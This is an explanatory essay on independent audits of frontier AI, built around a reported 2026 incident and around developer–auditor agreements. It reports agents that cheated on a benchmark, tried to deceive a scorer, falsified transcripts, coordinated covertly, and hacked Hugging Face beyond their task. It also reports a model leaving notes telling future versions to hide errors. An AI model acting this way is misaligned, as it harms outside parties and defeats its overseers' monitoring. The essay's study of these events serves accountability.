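# Independent auditing of advanced AI systems: what audits of planned and unplanned activities can and cannot establish

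## What an AI audit is, and what counts as a planned or unplanned activity

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds and runs it, against stated criteria and using evidence the auditor can check. It ends in a reported opinion. In an independent audit, the auditor is someone other than the developer. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long done comparable work, but AI auditing is new. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer goods or the food supply.

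An AI audit usually examines a model or an agent. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. A training run is the process that sets the weights. The developer trains the model first on huge quantities of text and then on tasks that give a numerical reward for success. This second stage, called reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever the model did to earn the reward. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

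Developers use models internally for programming, research and testing before releasing them to the public, and some models are never released. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover this internal use too, because a system can do harm even if no customer uses it. The best-documented case so far came from internal use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

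### Audit, evaluation and verification

According to Brundage and colleagues, the auditor of a leading AI company verifies the company's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. People who test models usually use "evaluation" more narrowly, to mean a test or analysis of what a system can do or tends to do, such as giving a model a hundred hacking problems and counting how many it solves. An evaluation of this kind is one source of evidence for an audit.

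Suppose a developer claims that agents under test have no direct internet access. An auditor can verify this by reading the network settings. An evaluation would run capable agents in the environment to see whether they can get out. The two methods would have given different results at OpenAI in July 2026. The agents in the break-in had no direct connection, so the claim was literally true, but they reached the internet through an internal server that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. An audit has to combine such results and judge them against a criterion, which here is presumably that agents under test cannot affect anyone outside the test environment.

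An audit has four parts. The object is whatever the auditor examines, such as a model, a company's safety procedures or one week of activity. The criteria are the standard the object has to meet. The evidence is what the auditor can inspect and check. The opinion is the auditor's conclusion, along with how far a reader can rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels for describing that reliability. A benchmark score has an object and some evidence, but it is not an audit because nobody has said what score would be acceptable or what follows from it.

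### Planned and unplanned activity

Planned activity is work that the people responsible for a system assigned or foresaw, including the steps they expected it to take. Anything else the system does is unplanned. Either kind can be harmful or harmless. For example, an agent told to fix a bug in a program might also keep a file of notes, tell the person in charge about a password exposed in the code, or try that password on another company's server. If nobody assigned or foresaw these actions, all three are unplanned, but the first is harmless, the second is useful, and only the third is harmful.

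Often people planned the goal but not how the AI would reach it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a mock social media site that showed a particular update time. The site's interface offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, and used them to change the time directly. It completed the task as instructed and was rewarded for the way it did so, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

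"Unplanned" here means that no person planned the activity. The AI system may have planned it in detail, over days, with a division of labour, so the word does not imply an accident or a malfunction.

Whether an activity counts as unplanned also depends on whose foresight counts. OpenAI reports that in late June 2026, on-call staff traced an alert to agents that were using a shared server as an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the board was. After that day, some people at OpenAI knew of the activity, but nobody had assigned it or decided to allow it. It seems best to still call it unplanned, since otherwise any lapse by a junior employee would turn misconduct into authorised work. But an auditor has to say who the "people responsible" are before applying the term.

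### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' conduct. METR, which tests AI systems, worked with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The figures below come from their investigation unless another source is named.

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specific known flaw in a target program, and no other, to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for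 persistence, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The benchmark's creators estimated that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198.

Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to complete them. Some noticed that they all installed software from the same internal server, and that they could leave messages on it by creating folders whose names were sentences. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a plea for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of all those launched, had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

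Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts (the stored text of each run) and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. They tried to swap their targets for easier ones, learn how the scoring program ran, and falsify their own transcripts. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

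The agents organised all of this work without any person planning it. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Agents appointed "owners" for shared equipment and set up vetoes. They also recruited agents whose budgets had nearly run out for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. Some agreed, writing that the result would help the others.

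The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. Agents were trying to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there. Starting with login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, they broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, obtained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

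OpenAI and METR give somewhat different accounts of what the agents were after. OpenAI writes that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak, and it found that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' runs. The investigators did not have time to check the classification carefully, and most agents voiced both motives. But many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal, which favours METR's account. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants them but would do little about one that wants to fool whoever is checking.

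The transcripts contradict a late July report in Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered the work cheating. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task. These scans covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they show that some agents recognised the limits of their task but can't establish what proportion did. One agent called the activity malicious and kept out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, but the hacking continued around it. Across all the transcripts, METR found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, but no agent tried to.

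### Who noticed, and how investigators rebuilt the events

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, it reported that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the activity and that it had reconstructed the sequence of events from more than 17,000 log entries. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion but did not know whose system it was, and it reported the matter to the police.

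OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI alerted it to a different problem, agents breaking into its internal infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. The companies then realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

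Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. (An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with some of the access its staff have, might have been there already.) The investigators had a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries reduced to the 70,000 or so messages and files, and a set of transcripts with the chain of thought intact. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, found by searching for any run that had interacted with the board. The two sets overlapped, so the total was about 1,300.

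The investigators traced messages back to the runs that wrote and read them. To test completeness, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action behind each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it, since many transcripts had pieces missing.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making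 the deception clear. METR found no instance of it lying but was not confident of catching one. The counts and quotations are more reliable than the general impressions of what the agents were like.

This was probably not an audit in the full sense, and METR's own word, "investigation", fits better. It had an object, the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and a great deal of evidence. But it had seven questions agreed with OpenAI instead of criteria, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response and the origin of the behaviour in training.

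### A failure of alignment, or of ordinary security

A system is aligned when it behaves as its developers intend. In the post that accompanied its report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Evidence from training, as well as the attack itself, supports this reading. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model, it found that cheating had become more frequent as training went on, and that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had also become more frequent in one run. Both had sometimes earned a reward. On this view, the July attack resulted from training, and some other test would eventually have led to similar behavior. The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, because METR's agreement did not cover training.

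SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes the other view. It repeats old lessons about isolating whatever executes code, keeping credentials short-lived and limited, and watching the accounts that machines use. It says the intruder's speed and autonomy were new, "not the moves it makes". Plenty of evidence supports this view too. Tens of thousands of untrusted programs shared one server, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access around the end of May. The June alert followed, and on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out.

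The events that followed come closest to testing the two readings against each other. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the hole it had found and replaced the server, which erased the old message board. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July. In the first minutes of 8 July agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new way to exchange messages. Repairing the known faults had delayed this by about a day. A defender of the security reading can fairly reply that the repair was too narrow and that proper isolation would have held. That may be true, but the isolation would have to hold against thousands of agents that keep looking for gaps, and why they keep looking is an alignment question.

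A finding by OpenAI complicates the alignment reading. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier rate under the instructions and software that its paying customers get. The behavior evidently depends heavily on the setup in which the models run. But this is the developer's own result, obtained after the incident, and instructions that suppress a tendency do not remove it.

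The security reading explains why the agents could get out, and the alignment reading explains why they tried. An auditor who used only the security reading would check the environment's containment and pass it once the flaws were fixed, while one who used only the alignment reading would study the training and might never ask why the June alert didn't stop anything.

On either reading, the auditor has to answer three questions: whether the record is complete, whether the recorded conduct was acceptable, and what the record can show about conduct nobody has seen yet. METR could put a figure on completeness, but it also reported that agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of its transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests as far as it could see. The break-in is easy to judge. It is much harder to judge an agent that passes a tip to another agent or looks around its sandbox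 when a tool fails, and OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. METR had wanted independent investigators to find out whether agents would do something worse in other circumstances, as The Decoder reported, but its agreement with OpenAI left that question out. The July transcripts come from two models, overwhelmingly from one, in a single kind of test with the safeguards turned down.

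## Why the auditor should be independent, and how to judge whether it is

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they worked in OpenAI's offices and used OpenAI's computing credits and a list of questions that OpenAI had agreed to. They still published an account of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's. An auditor can evidently be useful without being fully independent. How much independence an audit needs depends on what that independence is meant to achieve.

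### The case for an outsider

Most arguments for outside auditors start with the developer's financial interests. A developer that finds a serious fault in a model may have to delay a release while its competitors carry on, and according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the leading companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. These interests can bias an audit even if nobody lies, because reading transcripts involves hundreds of small decisions about whether an agent was confused or was deceiving someone. A reviewer whose employer would prefer "confused" will probably choose it more often than the evidence supports.

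Even an unbiased developer would have trouble getting people to believe it, because outsiders can't see the evidence. For example, OpenAI's finding that its research model cheated more as training went on is embarrassing, which makes it more credible, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it. An outsider with access can also test whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). It didn't accuse anyone of dishonesty, but it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

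The remaining argument for independence is that people who build a system can have blind spots. They know what they meant it to do and tend to check for that. When OpenAI's on-call staff traced the June alert to agents using a server as a message board, they advised that the run could continue. Someone who didn't know what was normal there might have asked what the agents were writing to each other.

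These arguments call for different kinds of independence. Another department of the same company could catch a blind spot. An auditor avoids the conflict of interest only if it has nothing to gain from a good result. The public gets no new reason to believe the developer unless the auditor can publish its findings.

### The case against

Insiders know the system far better than any outsider. The July investigators had only six days on site, so they had to have AI agents do most of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, later complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An engineer who had run the servers for a year might have found some of the answers in an afternoon.

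Access also creates a risk of leaks. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could carry that knowledge to a rival, even unintentionally. Reuters reported that companies and evaluators had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The companies' worry is reasonable, but the secrets are often the evidence an auditor needs. For example, a list of what a training run rewarded is commercially valuable, and it may also be the best explanation of why the model cheats.

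There are also too few auditors. Anthropic has given six METR staff wide access to its systems, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responded that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a vendor's comment to the press, not a study, but six people plainly can't read everything a company of that size produces. A rule against working at two developers at once would leave even fewer auditors for each developer.

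All of this would make an audit shallow or expensive. Worse, an audit could do harm by offering false comfort. Readers already discount what a developer says about its own safety, but they may stop doing so if an auditor that depends on the developer repeats the same claim, even though the evidence hasn't improved. That risk depends on how much an auditor favours whoever chooses and pays it, which economists have measured in a very different industry.

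### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Normally each plant chooses its auditor and pays it directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a change to this arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

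The new rules assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of actually taking the measurements. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched just under the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while repeat measurements found that 59% were. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The difference remained when the economists compared the same auditors under both sets of rules, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard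 deviation (a measure of how widely the plants differed), and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the cut.

The lesson about motives probably applies to AI too. The Gujarat auditors had the skill and equipment to report accurately, and they did so once plants could no longer replace them for it. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central funding and repeat measurements together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Audits might improve very little if an AI developer stopped paying its auditor but still chose it.

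The measurement is harder to transfer to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney, measure its emissions again and compare them with a legal limit, but nobody can measure whether a model will sabotage its developer's work next year. A second team could come close to repeating parts of an AI audit by rereading a random sample of transcripts and comparing its findings with the first team's. Gujarat also had plenty of interchangeable auditors to assign and a regulator with legal powers over the plants, whereas AI has a handful of capable evaluators who mostly work by invitation.

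Depending on developers for invitations may compromise an auditor's independence more than any fee. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI developers, though it accepts free computing credits. Yet METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their July report, according to Reuters. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Still, they faced roughly the same pressure as a Gujarat auditor deciding whether to record a bad reading, except that access was at stake rather than a fee.

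Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. An auditor paid by the developer risks losing a client if its report is unfavourable. Donors can pay instead, but the auditor then depends on them for its budget and still depends on the developer for access. Governments could also pay, or employ the auditors themselves. The arrangement closest to Gujarat's would be a levy on all developers, which someone other than the developers would use to hire and assign auditors. An auditor's next job would then no longer depend on a favourable report, provided the auditor also kept its access after an unfavourable one.

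### The warning from credit ratings

Some people want a market of licensed auditors. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, has proposed that governments set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get partial protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system in which the private regulators could also penalise developers.

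In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that such a market would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. An agency that refused therefore lost money immediately, while the penalty for an inflated rating was years away and never large enough to threaten the firm. The agencies had government certification, but it did not prevent this failure.

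Scholl doubts that reputation would keep auditors honest. Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, lost their clients after the fraud at Enron, but he says governments have since deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. He also thinks AI customers would put less pressure on auditors than the buyers of a building do. A building's buyer wants a strict fire inspection because their own property would burn, but some AI customers might prefer a lenient auditor because much of the harm from an AI system would fall on other people.

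Freedman replies that licensed auditors would "insulate the facts" from the political decisions about what to do with them. His side also argues that governments could withdraw the licence of an auditor whose clients failed to meet the standards, and that competition would push auditors to get better at measuring safety, which they badly need to do. Scholl answers that facts about vaccines have not stayed out of politics. He adds that auditors would compete on speed and price while enforcing the bare minimum unless they were randomly assigned, and that random assignment would remove the competition meant to drive improvement.

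The last point seems too strong. Gujarat assigned its auditors at random and still gave them a reason to do better by paying them for accuracy in the second year. Auditors can compete on accuracy when someone can check their work soon after they finish it, and the threat of losing a licence is also effective then. In an AI audit, someone could check whether the auditor noticed a message board that was in the logs, for example. But an auditor could misjudge the risk of a rare disaster for years before anyone knew, as the rating agencies did. Scholl's comparison holds up well for that kind of risk, and a licence alone would not give much protection.

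### A checklist

Someone reading an audit report can ask the following about the auditor:

- Who selected it, and can the developer drop it or reject individual members of its team? Even where a law requires an audit, a developer that may choose among auditors can avoid the strict ones.
- Who pays, including for computing and office space?
- What other business does it or its parent company have with the developer? Consulting work counts, and so do investments and takeover talks.
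- What can it see, and who decides when it asks for more? Refused requests are often more informative than the list of what it received.
- Can it talk to any employee in private?
- Can it publish without the developer's approval, including the fact that the audit took place?
- If the developer removes something, can the auditor tell readers so and say that it disagrees?

No current arrangement does well on every item. The last two probably matter most, because if an auditor can describe its own constraints, readers can take shortfalls on the other items into account.

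### METR's pilot of early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small-scale rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with the chain of thought intact, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use in a public report about all four.

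The pilot gave METR more control over publication than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies had no right to approve the pilot's public report. They got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response.

But any company could leave silently, at any point before it approved the use of its information. This is a serious weakness. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no way of knowing that the worst cases were missing. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it if it had.

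The redaction terms were also loose. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR says that maintaining good working relationships influenced these choices, but that it stands by its conclusions. Its unusual frankness about this pressure makes it easier to trust on the rest, though readers still can't tell what a less accommodating auditor would have written.

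### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

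Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

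METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when the scheme began. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

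This is the strongest of the three arrangements on access, interviews and publication, but its weak point is still how the auditor is selected. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic under an agreement that Anthropic offered, and Anthropic decides which evaluator belongs in which tier.

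The lower tiers need more caution. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and SecureBio needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also means that whether SecureBio gets those rights could depend on how Anthropic feels about the review.

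Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to sell Claude, Anthropic's model, to large businesses. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Readers of Faculty's reports should still know that its parent company makes money when Claude sells.

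### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The assessors' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, show that their terms differ a good deal.

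| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | A single training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
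| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

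The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a large gap. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another one, it could tell the board committee but not the public. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unreleased models confidential, but outsiders also know least about those models.

Apollo Research's publication terms are better in one respect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and the logs don't show it, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. The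 rule has some justification, since a careful newspaper would also want a second source, though it wouldn't have to ask the manager's employer to be that source. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Interviews are the weakest part of the OpenAI arrangements. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who approaches it without OpenAI's advance approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, whose story the station carried, that only two of the four assessors seemed to be able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. The June alert supports her argument,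 since no transcript would have revealed that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Goodfire's agreement looks more like consulting than auditing. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks all four are good choices, and also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that its client recently considered buying should not be the only source for a favourable finding about that client.

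METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and the access it agreed with OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, which said outside experts should ideally have an employee's access to code and infrastructure. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which readers may want to bear in mind.)

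Critics say that the agreements break Altman's promise, and they are right about access. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defends the agreements, saying that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That accord, which is voluntary and dates from September 2026, did not say how outside reviews should work, according to Reuters. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, but he takes OpenAI's silence about Altman's promise as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He is still glad OpenAI signed the agreements, since nobody was forcing it to.

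### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators. The dismissals matter for auditing because an auditor depends on employees who are willing to talk.

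The three say that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported.

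OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their open letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and said OpenAI does not dismiss people for that. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. They also praised the three researchers' contributions and agreed with the letter that being able to monitor models is important.

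The public evidence can't settle this. Both sides may even be describing the same conduct, if OpenAI regards some of what the researchers told METR as sensitive information that they should have kept to themselves. Until someone publishes the details, "mishandling sensitive information" could mean passing on trade secrets or answering an investigator's questions too fully.

The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. They know that three colleagues who dealt with outsiders lost their jobs, but they don't know exactly what contact was allowed. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule about what staff may tell an assessor. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already asked in a September letter for protection from retaliation as one of the minimum conditions for outside evaluation.

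The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI included METR among the assessors it named in November. Korbak said that embedded auditing works only if auditors actually get an employee's access, and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

### Since the November agreements

The terms could still improve. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Apollo's team will stay for four months. METR tentatively planned to repeat its pilot with several companies in late 2026. If it does, the first thing to check is whether a company can still withdraw without anyone knowing.

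OpenAI also faces scrutiny from an outsider it did not choose. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations by an opponent in court, and a lawsuit is a slow and hostile way to learn how a model behaves. But a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its employees testify, and none of the assessors can do either.

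## Stating the claim and obtaining a complete record of activity

Once an auditor has access to a developer, it needs a claim narrow enough that some piece of evidence could show it to be false. Many people worry that AI systems will turn against the companies that build them, but that worry is too broad to check directly against records. After choosing a narrower claim, the auditor needs a record complete enough to contain any evidence against it.

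### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI starts from a worry about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, divides this worry into four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out, even when testers deliberately try to provoke it (they call this red teaming).
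- "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use."
- If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. To check the claim about training, Apollo has to see what earned a reward. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get the rewards and available reasoning from reinforcement learning runs, along with relevant code and datasets. Apollo can also query checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. To check the claim about internal use, Apollo needs the activity record, which is all the stored evidence of what the models did. To check the claim about detection, Apollo could test whether OpenAI's monitors (automated readers that flag transcripts) catch reasoning that Apollo already knows is there.

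The claims also depend on each other. If nobody could detect subversive reasoning, a clean record of internal use would mean little, because the subversion would look like ordinary work.

Splitting up the worry also makes bad news easier to interpret. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This seems to count against the claim about training but doesn't settle the question, because a model can do something during training without being rewarded for it. Apollo would have to check whether runs with such notes scored higher than similar runs without them.

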